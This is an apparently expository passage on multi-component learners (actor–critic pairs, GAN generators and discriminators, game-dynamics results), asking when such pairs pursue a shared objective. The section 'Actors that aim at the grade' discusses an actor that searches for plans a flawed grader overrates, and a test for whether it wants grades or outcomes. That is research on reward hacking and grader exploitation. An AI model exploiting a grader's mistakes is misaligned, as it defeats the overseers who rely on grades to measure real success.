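For the actor–critic learner, Jørgensen and colleagues assume a critic that is accurate about both levers. The critic's stated objective doesn't guarantee this accuracy, because it scores only the forecast for the lever the actor pulls. Suppose the left lever opens the box with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.7, but the critic forecasts 0.1 and 0.7. The actor pulls the right lever because it has the higher forecast. That forecast is already correct, and the critic can't improve its score by correcting the other one. The pair is then in a Nash equilibrium, earning 0.7 when it could earn 0.9, so equilibrium alone doesn't make it pursue reward. The critic also needs evidence about actions the actor doesn't favour, which developers usually provide by making the actor try other actions occasionally.

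Even with such exploration, the critic takes time to learn. Suppose it moves a forecast a tenth of the way towards each reward it observes, and the left lever's average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9. After *n* pulls of that lever, the forecast is on average 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.9ⁿ, which passes 0.7 on the twelfth pull. If the actor tries the left lever once in every 20 pulls, this takes about 240 pulls in total. Until then, an observer who expects the pair to pull the better lever will usually be wrong.

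Jørgensen and colleagues' framework doesn't model this delay, because it models equilibria, in which each component's policy already fits the others'. They note that it can accommodate components that respond only approximately well, but that it doesn't describe learning itself or cover learners that cycle. In this framework, the claim that the pair pursues reward is about where the pair settles after each change, if it settles.

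The attribution also depends on what the model includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the modeller leaves out an agent's real objective, their procedure labels the nearest earlier cause as the objective. A model of the learner that omits the reward, for instance, would show an agent whose goal is an open box. It predicts as well as a model that includes the reward while open boxes are rewarded, and fails only when someone starts rewarding shut ones.

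### Critics that err

A real critic is a neural network whose forecasts are never exactly right, and some of its errors change what the pair pursues. Suppose a critic's forecast for the left lever is always 0.3 too high, perhaps because the network is too small to represent the levers correctly. With the original levers, it forecasts 0.5 for the left and 0.7 for the right, so the actor still pulls the right one. If the left lever's true chance rises to 0.5, its forecast rises to 0.8, and the actor switches to the left lever even though the right one is still better. The pair is still a collective agent, but its objective is now the reward plus a bonus of 0.3 for pulling the left lever, which no one designed and neither component has as its own objective.

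Random errors in the critic's forecasts also lead to overestimates, because the actor picks the lever with the highest forecast. Suppose two levers are both worth 0.5, and each forecast is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Each forecast is right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.6 unless both are low. Both are low a quarter of the time, so the forecast for the chosen lever averages 0.55. With ten levers, it would average almost exactly 0.6. In tasks with many steps, the critic learns partly from its own forecasts of what later actions will earn, so an overestimate at one step can spread to earlier ones.

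Researchers first studied this bias in learners without a separate actor. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) showed in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that it also affects actor–critic learners. To correct it, they trained two critics and based further training on the lower of the two forecasts. If the actor in the example follows the first critic and the second critic's errors are independent, the lower forecast for the chosen lever averages 0.475. This is slightly too low, but an underestimate does less harm than an overestimate because the actor tends to avoid actions that look bad and seek out those that look good. Many later methods also use the lowest forecast, some with more than two critics.

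Overestimation is a bigger danger when a learner has only a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. Suppose the records come from someone who always pulled the right lever and opened the box 70 per cent of the time. Any forecast for the left lever fits these records. If the critic happens to forecast 0.9, the actor switches to that untested lever, and no reward arrives to correct the forecast.

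*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by making the critic an opponent. The critic chooses forecasts that roughly fit the records but make the actor look as bad as possible compared with the recorded behaviour. The actor is the leader and the critic the follower, so the actor is scored on the worst comparison that the records allow. In the example, the critic forecasts 0 for the left lever. An actor that pulls that lever with probability *p* then scores 0.7*p* below the recorded behaviour, so its best choice is *p* = 0. With enough data and suitable conditions, the method gives a policy at least as good as the one in the records.

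Here the components really are opposed, which makes the pair more reliable but also changes its objective. If the left lever opens the box with probability 0.9, the pair will never learn this, and it won't respond to any change in that lever unless someone collects new records. Its objective is better described as improving on past behaviour under every forecast consistent with the evidence.

### Actors that aim at the grade

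A critic's errors become more dangerous when an actor searches for them. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against designs in which an actor proposes plans and is motivated to get high grades for them from a critic. Such an actor is aligned with the grades, not with what they are supposed to measure. If the critic would mistakenly give a worthless plan top grades, the actor would be looking for that plan.

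How much this matters depends on how hard the actor searches. Suppose an actor writes plans for opening the box, and the best working plan earns a grade of 0.9. One plan in a million is worthless, but the grader mistakenly gives it a 1. An actor that considers ten random plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan. An actor that searches every plan will find one and choose it. Kenton and colleagues' actor picks the highest forecast available, so it is a grade-seeker in this sense, but with only two levers it has almost nothing to exploit.

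Turner's argument is about what a trained agent is trying to do, and grading an agent during training need not make it care about grades. Training might instead produce an actor that wants the box open, or one that pulls the right lever out of habit. A variant of the causal test can help show whether an actor wants high grades or an open box. A developer could tell the actor that the grader has broken and now gives the highest grades to plans that leave the box shut. An actor that wants high grades will switch to those plans, while one that wants the box open will ignore the grader.

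*Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner's follow-up, describes an alternative in which an agent's values guide its thinking but are not what it tries to maximise. Such values wouldn't need to withstand a determined search for their weaknesses, because the agent would have no reason to conduct one. For example, an agent that values learning and can reflect on its own thinking would avoid ideas that merely seem educational, since following them would mean learning less.

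A good reply is that someone still has to give the agent the right values, and this can fail for the same reason grading fails. If the developers reward an actor for a photograph of an open box because they mistake it for the real thing, the actor may come to value photographs. It will then pursue them with all its ability, without trying to fool anyone. The two designs have different weaknesses, and which is worse depends on how large the errors are. A grader only has to be good enough to withstand the actor it faces, and it may do better if it can examine the actor's reasoning as well as the final plan. Turner's side can answer that an agent with slightly wrong values may still do mostly good things, whereas an actor seeking high grades will exploit even a small flaw in the grader. But this assumes that the mistake in the values is harmless, and the photograph example shows it may not be.

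Ordinary actor–critic training has some protection against the critic's mistakes that a system for grading untested plans lacks. If the actor takes an action that the critic overrates, the reward is lower on average than the critic predicted, and the critic lowers its prediction. The actor's search for actions the critic rates highly therefore helps expose the critic's mistakes. This works only if the critic receives the true reward, the reward measures what the designer wanted, and no single bad action does lasting harm. When the grade is the only feedback, the actor can keep exploiting the same mistake indefinitely.

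## Generators and discriminators: matching the data as the intended equilibrium

Developers train a generator against a discriminator to get images that match the data, but neither network has this as its objective. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the pair a single payoff, which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers:

*V* = average of log *D*(*x*) over real images + average of log(1 − *D*(*x*)) over generated images

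*D*(*x*) is the discriminator's probability that the image *x* is real. The generator can change only the second average, because it cannot affect the real images.

To find the best discriminator for a fixed generator, take one image at a time. If *x* has probability *p* in the data and *g* under the generator, it contributes *p* log *D* + *g* log(1 − *D*) to the payoff, which is highest at

*D* = *p*/(*p* + *g*)

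If someone mixed equal numbers of real and generated images, this would be the fraction of the copies of *x* that were real. Goodfellow and colleagues put this discriminator back into the payoff and found that

*V* = −log 4 + 2 × JS(*p*, *g*)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the sum of ½*p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½*g* log(*g*/*m*) over all images, where *m* is the average of *p* and *g*. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0, if the distributions are identical, to about 0.693, if they have no images in common. A generator that lowers the payoff against the best discriminator therefore also moves closer to the data. The lowest payoff it can reach is −log 4, or about −1.386, which it reaches only by matching the data exactly.

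### A generator with two possible outputs

Suppose there are only two possible images, a cat and a dog. The data contain equal numbers of each, but the generator produces 80 per cent cats and 20 per cent dogs. The best discriminator puts the probability that an image came from the data at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) = 0.385 for the cat and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.714 for the dog. The divergence is about 0.051 and the payoff about −1.285.

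If this discriminator is held fixed, each cat the generator produces contributes log(1 − 0.385) = −0.486 to the second average, and each dog contributes log(1 − 0.714) = −1.253. The generator is trained to minimize the payoff, so its best response is to produce only dogs. The payoff then falls to about −1.899, which is lower than at the intended equilibrium, but the divergence rises to about 0.216, so the images match the data worse than before. The alternative generator objective that Goodfellow and colleagues recommend leads to the same choice, because it rewards images with high scores and the dog has the higher score.

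This is a small example of mode collapse, in which a generator covers only a few of the clusters (modes) in its data. A generator trained on photographs of animals might produce convincing images of dogs in one pose and nothing else. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it can happen if the generator trains too much without updates to the discriminator.

The outcome is different if the generator moves in small steps and the discriminator finds its new best response after each one:

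| Generator's share of cats | Score for the cat | Score for the dog | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.385 | 0.714 | 0.051 |
| 70% | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.021 |
| 60% | 0.455 | 0.556 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

At every step the generator shifts towards the image with the higher score, as it did against the frozen discriminator. It stops at half dogs only because the dog's advantage shrinks as dogs become more common. At 50 per cent the two images score equally, just as heads and tails pay equally for a player at the equilibrium of matching pennies. If the discriminator stayed at one half for both images, the generator would score just as well by producing only dogs.

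### When the pair acts as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues applied a test of collective agency to the actor and the critic. The same test can be applied to the generator and the discriminator, though the result is an inference from their framework and not one of their theorems. The proposed single agent chooses a share of cats to minimise the divergence from the data.

Suppose an experimenter raises the share of cats in the data to 90 per cent. If the generator is the leader and the discriminator always gives its best response, the generator moves to 90 per cent cats. It matches any other share too, so the single-agent description is correct. But if the discriminator is frozen at 0.385 and 0.714, the generator still produces only dogs and the divergence rises to about 0.53, which is the same failure as with the frozen critic.

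The description also fails if the networks take turns making a full best response to each other's last choice. When the generator produces only dogs, the new discriminator gives cats a score of 1, so the generator switches to producing only cats. The next discriminator gives dogs a score of 1, and the generator switches back. This cycle is the same whether 50 or 90 per cent of the data are cats, so an observer can't learn the proportion from the generator's output.

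The cat-and-dog game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every image a one-half probability of being real. An observer who assumes that the pair is at a Nash equilibrium therefore makes the same prediction as one who treats the pair as a single agent. But assuming equilibrium gives no reason to think that the pair will reach it, and the assumption can't be used if a game has no Nash equilibrium.

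The case for treating the generator and discriminator as one agent thus depends on the generator moving first and the discriminator responding. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the solution this way, with the discriminator's maximisation as an inner loop inside the generator's minimisation. The convergence proof by Goodfellow and colleagues also assumes that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step, and that training can adjust the generator's probabilities directly rather than through a network's weights. Over a decade later, *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) still ties the divergence result to an idealised setting with an optimal discriminator.

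Real training only approximates this. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that training the discriminator to completion each time would take too much computation and, with a finite dataset, make it overfit. They suggested a few discriminator steps for every generator step, and used one in their experiments. They expected the discriminator to stay near its best response as long as the generator changed slowly enough.

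*Convergence and Sample Complexity of SGD in GANs* (Kontonis, Liu and Tzamos, 2020) later gave a proof that covers actual gradient steps, for a very simple generator. The data come from a one-layer network with unknown weights, and the generator has the same structure, so a perfect match is possible. Before each generator step, the discriminator starts again from random weights and trains until it is nearly optimal. Given enough examples and steps, the generator has a 99 per cent chance of ending up as close to the data as the developer chose in advance. Other researchers had found that in a similar setting the networks diverge without this inner loop, and Kontonis and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the loop is necessary. But they had to design a discriminator with a single best response that gradient steps could find, and the ideal discriminator would have been too complicated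 to build even for a generator this simple.

### Generators that cannot match the data

If a generator can match the data, matching it is part of a Nash equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) point out in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that this is of limited use, because a developer has only a finite set of photographs and a generator that matched that set exactly would only reproduce them. Taken literally, then, the intended equilibrium is something the developer doesn't want. Developers also restrict their networks to keep training stable, and a restricted generator often can't match the training set.

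Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that when a generator can't match its data, the game may have no Nash equilibrium. In their example, the data follow a bell curve, and the generator produces a bell curve that can be centred anywhere but is always narrower than the data's. Suppose the data are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, and the generator's standard deviation can't exceed 1. The generator that minimises the divergence is then centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Its outputs are concentrated near zero, so the best discriminator against it gives 0 a score of only 0.33 but gives 3 a score of 0.94. If that discriminator stays fixed, the generator scores better the farther it moves its curve to the right. This generator is therefore not part of a Nash equilibrium, and by Farnia and Ozdaglar's theorem no other generator is either.

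This doesn't happen in every such case. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that if the generator's curve is always too wide instead of too narrow, the best generator is part of a Nash equilibrium in two Wasserstein versions of the game. In these versions, the best discriminator measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

A leader that anticipates the discriminator's response can still settle on the best generator in either case. If the narrow curve moves right, the discriminator lowers its scores there, and the generator ends up worse off than at zero. So the single-agent description can still apply where Nash equilibria don't exist, although the agent's aim is then to get as close to the data as it can.

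### Freezing the discriminator in real networks

Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested whether ordinary training ends at a Nash equilibrium. They trained two Wasserstein generator-discriminator pairs and one pair with the original payoff and a restricted discriminator, all using DCGAN, a standard convolutional architecture. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA (celebrity faces). After 200,000 generator steps, they froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for 10,000 more.

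A generator at a Nash equilibrium cannot improve its objective, but in all six experiments the objective improved rapidly from the start, while the pictures lost their quality completely. The all-dogs generator similarly raised its score by leaving out cats, but a network that produces thousands of pixels has many more ways to raise its score.

One objection is that the networks may not have finished training, since a pair still approaching a Nash equilibrium would fail the same test. But this would not explain why good images became so bad. It also fits poorly with a second experiment, in which Farnia and Ozdaglar again started from the trained pair but let the discriminator readjust a little before each generator step. The generator's objective then changed only slightly, and the images kept their quality.

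In the second experiment, the generator lowered this payoff:

*V*λ(*G*, *D*) = max over *D*′ of [*V*(*G*, *D*′) − (λ/2) × ‖*D*′ − *D*‖²]

Here *D* is the trained discriminator, *D*′ is its readjusted version, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from *D*. Farnia and Ozdaglar call a Nash equilibrium of this modified game a proximal equilibrium. It becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium when λ is very large, because the discriminator can't move, and a leader–follower equilibrium when λ is zero, because the discriminator can respond freely. The experiment supports the idea that these generators depend on a follower, but because it used λ = 0.1, it tested only a follower that stays close to *D*.

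Farnia and Ozdaglar then trained pairs with the modified payoff. They measured image quality with the inception score, a common measure for which higher is better. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the change raised the score from 2.52 to 4.23 for one Wasserstein pair and from 5.12 to 5.72 for a pair with the original payoff.

### Points that are stable only while the opponent moves

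Around the same time, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) looked directly at the shape of the losses in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained generator-discriminator pairs on a mixture of two bell curves, on MNIST with DCGAN, and on CIFAR-10 with a deeper residual network. They used both the original game, with the stronger generator objective, and a Wasserstein game.

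For each trained pair, they used the Jacobian of the joint gradient to check whether the two networks would return to the same point after a small push, and they checked whether the generator's loss was at a minimum with the discriminator held fixed. Most pairs were at stable points, but none of the generators was at a minimum. Each was at a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The generator could therefore lower its loss while the discriminator stayed fixed, so these pairs weren't at a Nash equilibrium, even though their images scored well.

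It may seem strange that gradient descent stays at a point with a way down. Berard and colleagues give an example in which the generator controls two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the discriminator controls one, *c*. The generator lowers

(*b* − *ca* − 1)² − ½(*a* + *cb* − 1)²

and the discriminator lowers *c*(5*a* + 4*b* − 9). The pair rests at *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 0. With *c* fixed at 0, the generator's loss is (*b* − 1)² − ½(*a* − 1)², so it could gain by moving *a* away from 1 in either direction.

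Suppose *a* rises to 1.1. The generator's gradient, −0.1, pushes *a* higher still. But the discriminator's gradient is now 5.5 + 4 − 9 = 0.5, which pushes *c* down five times as hard. By the time *c* has fallen to −0.1, the generator's gradient has changed sign, and *a* starts to fall. The two components spiral into the resting point. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle, which rolls off unless the saddle rotates fast enough to trap it in the middle. Physicists trap ions in the same way, using an electric field.

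The trained networks showed similar rotation around their stable points, so the circling of the *xy* game also occurs outside toy examples. But some results don't fit the view that the generator leads and the discriminator follows. In the original game on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was at a saddle of its own loss too, so its response wasn't even locally best. A few trained pairs weren't at stable points, and their images were about as good as those of the stable pairs.

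### Measuring how far a pair is from equilibrium

A developer can't tell from the two networks' losses how training is going, because each network's progress changes the other's loss. One proposed measure is the duality gap, which is the sum of the most each network could gain by changing while the other stays fixed. When the generator produces 80 per cent cats and the discriminator is at its best response, the discriminator can gain nothing and the generator can lower the payoff from −1.285 to −1.899, so the gap is 0.614. The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In the bell-curve example, however, it is large even for the best available generator, because the generator can always gain by moving against a fixed discriminator.

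Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, replaced the generator's part of this measure with one that lets the discriminator readjust, as in Farnia and Ozdaglar's modified payoff. They compared both gaps with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features of real and generated images as extracted by a trained classifier. A low FID means similar images. The correlations over the training of a Wasserstein pair were:

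| Dataset | Ordinary gap and FID | Proximal gap and FID |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.845 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.213 | 0.738 |
| CelebA | 0.263 | 0.699 |

The proximal gap follows image quality more closely than the ordinary gap does on all three datasets, and the difference is largest where the images are more complicated than digits. Some of this correlation may arise because the proximal gap and the FID both tend to fall during training. But the ordinary gap could also have fallen during training, and it tracked the FID poorly on two of the datasets.

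Sidheekh and colleagues also prove that, for the main kinds of generator–discriminator game, the generator matches the data if and only if the pair is at a leader–follower equilibrium. This gives theoretical support to the single-agent description, but only where the generator is able to match the data. If it is too restricted to do so, its best choice as leader is the closest match available.

Another of their experiments gives a reason not to treat this result as a training recipe. They trained a Wasserstein pair on MNIST for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and varied the number of discriminator updates for each generator update. The images got worse as the number of discriminator updates grew, and training diverged as that number approached ten, even though a faster follower should have helped. Farnia and Ozdaglar had obtained good images with five updates, so details of the set-up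 probably matter. Taking more steps doesn't guarantee that a discriminator will get closer to its best response, and a very good discriminator may give the generator a poor training signal.

### Newer losses with the same equilibrium

These experiments used networks that are small and old by current standards. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues rebuilt the method with modern components, calling the result R3GAN, in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025). They trace mode collapse to the way the original discriminator scores each image separately. If one boundary separates all the real images from all the generated ones, the generator can improve its score by moving each generated image just across the nearest part of that boundary. The objective doesn't reward it for spreading its images over all the modes.

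R3GAN's discriminator scores a generated image relative to a real one, an idea from earlier work. This keeps a decision boundary near each real image, so a generator can't score well by producing only similar images. Huang and colleagues also penalise the discriminator when its scores change steeply between similar images, whether real or generated. When the generator's output matches the data, the discriminator's scores should be flat, because any slope would push the generator away from the match.

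They tested the changes on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common combinations of digits. With both penalties, the generator produced 693 of the combinations under the original loss and all 1,000 under the relative loss. With only the penalty on real images, training diverged under either loss. The generator matches the data at the intended equilibrium of both games, so an observer who knew only this equilibrium could not have predicted that the generator trained with the original loss would miss 307 combinations.

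R3GAN also produced good images. On a dataset of faces, it scored an FID of 2.75 (lower is better), against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an influential earlier generator. On small ImageNet images, it scored 2.09 in a single pass, slightly better than the 2.23 of a diffusion model that needed 79 passes. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested it on large ImageNet images or text-to-image generation.

They also prove that training converges if it starts close enough to the intended equilibrium. A pair that reached that equilibrium would pass the frozen-discriminator test, since a flat discriminator gives the generator no gradient to follow. But they admit that networks are very unlikely to be that close early in training. The proof also relies on assumptions like those of earlier work, and Berard and colleagues had already called one of those, that the generator can fully capture the real distribution,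 unrealistic.

### Distilling diffusion models

Much current work on image generation uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. This is slow, so developers distil such a model (the teacher) into a generator that needs only one or a few steps (the student). This distillation is a new use for discriminators. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes adversarial losses as widely used for it. A common discriminator design is a frozen copy of a diffusion model with small trainable parts added on top.

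The same paper trains a two-step student on images from an eight-step teacher instead of real photographs. At the intended equilibrium, the student matches the teacher, including any faults the teacher has. The payoff does not distinguish photographs from other images that the developer labels as real, so "matching the data" means matching whichever images the developer gives that label.

Distillation also offers a way to ask whether the pair's aim depends on opposition. From the formula for the best discriminator,

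log[*D*/(1 − *D*)] = log *p* − log *g*

A generator that follows the slope of this quantity therefore moves towards images that are more common in the data than in its own output. Score distillation instead estimates the slopes of log *p* and log *g* separately. It takes the first from the teacher and the second from an extra network that learns to model the student's output. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) points out that the adversarial method implicitly estimates the difference between these two slopes, and combines the two methods.

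The extra network in score distillation is trained only to model the student's output accurately, so it isn't opposed to the student and is more like a critic than a discriminator. It can still guide the student towards matching the data, although score distillation minimises a different divergence from adversarial training. Both methods need a component that keeps its estimate up to date as the generator changes. Opposition is one way to get such a component, but the pair's tendency to match the data doesn't depend on opposition.

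*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) shows that image quality can decline when the discriminator stops keeping up with the generator. Li and colleagues distil two large text-to-image models, SDXL and SD3.5-M, into one-step generators using only an adversarial loss. Their discriminator receives a random mixture of the features that a frozen, pretrained network extracts from each image. In earlier designs, developers drew this mixture once and kept it throughout training. With a fixed mixture, Li and colleagues found that image quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse.

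During the decline, the discriminator barely changed and still confidently separated real from generated images, with an average gap of about 5.0 between its raw scores for the two groups. But when the researchers replaced the mixture with a new random one and changed nothing else, the gap fell to about zero. They also trained simple classifiers to tell real images from generated ones, and these generally did worse with the original mixture than with a new one. The generator had apparently removed the differences visible through the original mixture and left others in place.

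Li and colleagues redraw the mixture periodically, for example every 5,000 steps, without restarting either network. In their tests, this prevented the late decline. The full method reached an FID of 11.03 for SDXL and 13.73 for SD3.5-M, better than the multi-step teachers. Their explanation is that the two networks adapt to each other around a single view of the images. This is plausible and fits the finding that changing only the discriminator's view changed the course of training, but the evidence comes from one system.

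### What a good generator shows

If a pair produces a good generator at a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, that is evidence against the claim that a Nash equilibrium was the pair's goal. In the experiments by Berard and colleagues, most pairs had settled at points they would return to after a small push. If one applies Nagel's idea that a goal-directed system compensates for disturbances, these pairs were directed at points where the generator could still have improved its own objective while the discriminator stayed fixed. The developers were still satisfied with the images, so their purpose didn't require a Nash equilibrium either.

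The claim that the pair aims to match the data is harder to reject. Failing the frozen-discriminator test is expected if the generator is a leader, and the images stayed good when the discriminator could respond. But good images are weak evidence of a match. A person looking at samples from the StackedMNIST generator that covered 693 combinations might see nothing wrong, because samples don't show what the generator fails to produce. The FID can also miss differences that its classifier doesn't detect.

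The pair tends to reduce the differences between real and generated images that its current discriminator can detect. This description is narrower than the intended equilibrium, and it best fits both the successes and the failures. It amounts to a goal of matching the data if the discriminator can detect every difference and adjusts as the generator changes. It correctly predicts that a generator will neglect differences its discriminator can't detect, as in the experiments with a fixed mixture, and will stop matching the data altogether if the discriminator is frozen. An observer who took the intended equilibrium to be the goal would not have predicted either result.

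The generator doesn't have even this narrower goal by itself. The same network, with the same objective and weights, made good faces while its discriminator was learning and ruined them when the discriminator stopped learning. A released generator keeps making good images because its weights no longer change. If a developer resumed training it against a saved copy of its old discriminator, it would do better on its objective, but its images would probably deteriorate.

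## What opposed learners do when they do not settle

When a generator and a discriminator take turns fully best-responding to each other, the generator alternates between producing only cats and only dogs. Learners that adjust gradually can also fail to settle, as in the *xy* game, but their average behaviour may still approach the equilibrium.

A common gradual rule is multiplicative weights. Each player has a weight for each option and picks options with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round, the player multiplies each weight by *e* to the power η × *u*, where *u* is the option's average payoff against the opponent's current mix and η is the step size. Options with high payoffs become more likely, and no option's probability ever reaches zero.

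### Thirty-two rounds of matching pennies

Suppose η is ¼, Even starts with an 80 per cent chance of showing heads, and Odd starts at 50 per cent. In round 1, heads and tails both earn Even zero on average, so Even's mix stays the same. Odd earns −0.6 on average from heads and 0.6 from tails. Odd therefore multiplies the weight on heads by 0.86 and the weight on tails by 1.16, and shows heads 42.6 per cent of the time in round 2. Tails is now slightly better for Even too. In round 3, Even's chance of heads drops to 78.8 per cent and Odd's to 35.4. Later rounds go as follows:

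| Round | Even's chance of heads | Odd's chance of heads | Even's average so far | Odd's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 8 | 52% | 16% | 71% | 29% |
| 16 | 12% | 52% | 47% | 29% |
| 24 | 53% | 91% | 41% | 46% |
| 32 | 93% | 52% | 51% | 54% |

In round 8 Even is close to 50:50, but Odd shows tails 84 per cent of the time, so Even still does better with tails and moves past the middle. Odd then starts to lose and turns back towards heads. By round 32 the pair has circled the equilibrium once and is back near its starting point, with Even leaning further towards heads than before. Yet the averages are 51 and 54 per cent.

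The update rule explains why the averages end up near one half. Each round changes the logarithm of Even's odds of heads by 2η(2*q* − 1), where *q* is Odd's chance of heads. Adding up *T* rounds and rearranging gives

Odd's average chance of heads = ½ + (total change in Even's log-odds)/(4η*T*)

Over the 32 rounds, Even's log-odds rose by 1.29, so Odd's average is 0.5 + 1.29/32 = 0.54. If Odd kept leaning towards heads on average, Even's log-odds would rise without limit. As long as they stay bounded, Odd's average must approach one half.

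Freund and Schapire proved a general version for multiplicative weights in 1999. Their proof uses regret, which is how much more a player could have earned per round by sticking to the best single choice in hindsight. If both players' regret in a zero-sum game shrinks to zero, their average choices approach a Nash equilibrium. For regret to shrink all the way to zero, the players have to reduce their step size as the game goes on.

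### Why the play keeps circling

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied how the players' strategies move while their average over time converges. They analysed a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights, idealised to take infinitely small steps. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their options, then from almost every starting point the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different rules from the family.

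The proof follows a cloud of nearby starting points instead of a single one. Measured in log-odds, the cloud may stretch and bend, but its volume never changes, so it can't collapse onto the equilibrium. The players also can't drift away, because a certain quantity stays constant. In matching pennies with multiplicative weights, this means the product *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) stays fixed, where *p* and *q* are the two players' chances of heads. A cloud of fixed volume that moves forever within a bounded region has to keep overlapping its earlier positions.

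With steps of a definite size, the product is no longer constant, and it fell from 0.04 to 0.015 over the 32 rounds because the pair spirals outwards like the learners in the *xy* game. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that if the equilibria leave some options unused, the players gradually abandon those options and then circle among the rest. The players settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player sticks to one option in it.

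A good average is weak evidence about how the learners played, because strong guarantees about averages can hold whether the play diverges, repeats or is chaotic (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*).

Some update rules do bring the play itself to equilibrium, which researchers call last-iterate convergence. Milionis and colleagues list several that provably do this in zero-sum games, including optimistic mirror descent. An optimistic learner acts as if each payoff will change again by as much as it just did, so it uses twice the current payoff minus the previous one. With η = ¼, two ordinary multiplicative-weights learners near the equilibrium of matching pennies move about 3 per cent further from it each round, while two optimistic ones eventually move about 3 per cent closer each round. As in the *xy* game, the update rule determines whether the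 pair settles.

### Averaging networks instead of choices

A developer whose networks keep circling might hope to average them, just as each player's probability of heads can be averaged over past rounds in matching pennies. Averaging works in that game because a player's payoff is linear in the probabilities, so playing the average probability gives the same result as picking a past round at random and using its probability.

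Averaging two networks' weights does not necessarily average their behaviour. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply the input by 6, but their average is (0, 0), which turns every input into zero. A developer can instead average the networks' behaviour by keeping both and picking one at random for each new output.

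*Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) builds training around this idea by adapting fictitious play, an old learning rule in which each player makes a best response to the opponent's whole history instead of its latest move. The discriminator trains against a mixture of all past generators, and the generator trains against a mixture of all past discriminators. In an example with two outputs, one of which makes up 25 per cent of the data, each new generator still produces only one output. But the share of generators that produce the rarer output approaches 25 per cent, so the mixture comes to match the data.

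Ge and colleagues prove that this happens in general if the networks have enough capacity and every best response is exact. They also prove that a single discriminator approaches the ideal one, so a developer needs to keep only the latest discriminator. The guarantee for generators covers only the mixture, so if a developer released the newest generator alone, it might produce nothing but dogs.

Oliehoek, van der Pol and colleagues (2017), in *GANGs*, also look for an equilibrium among mixtures of networks. A computer stores each weight with limited precision, so a given architecture allows only finitely many networks. Every finite game has an equilibrium if players can mix their choices, but there may be none for a single pair of weight settings. Mixtures also keep a player from getting stuck where small changes to its weights don't help but a larger change would. If a very different network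 would do better, the player can improve by using it slightly more often.

The number of possible networks is enormous, so their method starts with one generator and one discriminator and adds to them. Each round trains a new generator against the current mixture of discriminators, and a new discriminator against the current mixture of generators. If the two new networks together do better than the current mixtures, the method adds them to the collection and recomputes the equilibrium proportions of the whole collection. Otherwise it stops. In their later paper, Oliehoek and colleagues report less mode collapse than with standard training, and mixtures that are harder for an opponent to exploit.

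They call the stopping point a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, because it means only that one more training run, of the kind the developer has the computing power to do, yields no improvement. A developer with more computing power might find one. Saying that such a pair has reached its goal is therefore also a claim about how hard someone searched for a better move.

### Limits on reaching equilibrium

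Optimistic learners can reach equilibrium in zero-sum games, but Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no rule in a broad class reaches equilibrium in every game. These rules are deterministic, depend continuously on the players' current mixed choices, and never move players away from a Nash equilibrium. A rule counts as convergent if some continuous score, called a Lyapunov function, keeps falling until the players reach an equilibrium and is equal at any two equilibria connected by a continuous path of equilibria. They give a two-player game with three options each for which no rule in the class is convergent.

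This bears on whether a pair has a single objective, because a Lyapunov function, like a potential function, is a quantity that the joint movement always lowers. In the theorem's example, no rule of this kind can make two players act as if they were jointly minimising a score whose resting points are exactly the equilibria.

The obstacle is geometric. The equilibria of that game form a closed loop inside the four-dimensional space of mixed choices, which has no holes. If every point slid steadily down to the loop, the whole space would shrink onto something with a hole, which is impossible for the same reason that nobody can shrink a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it.

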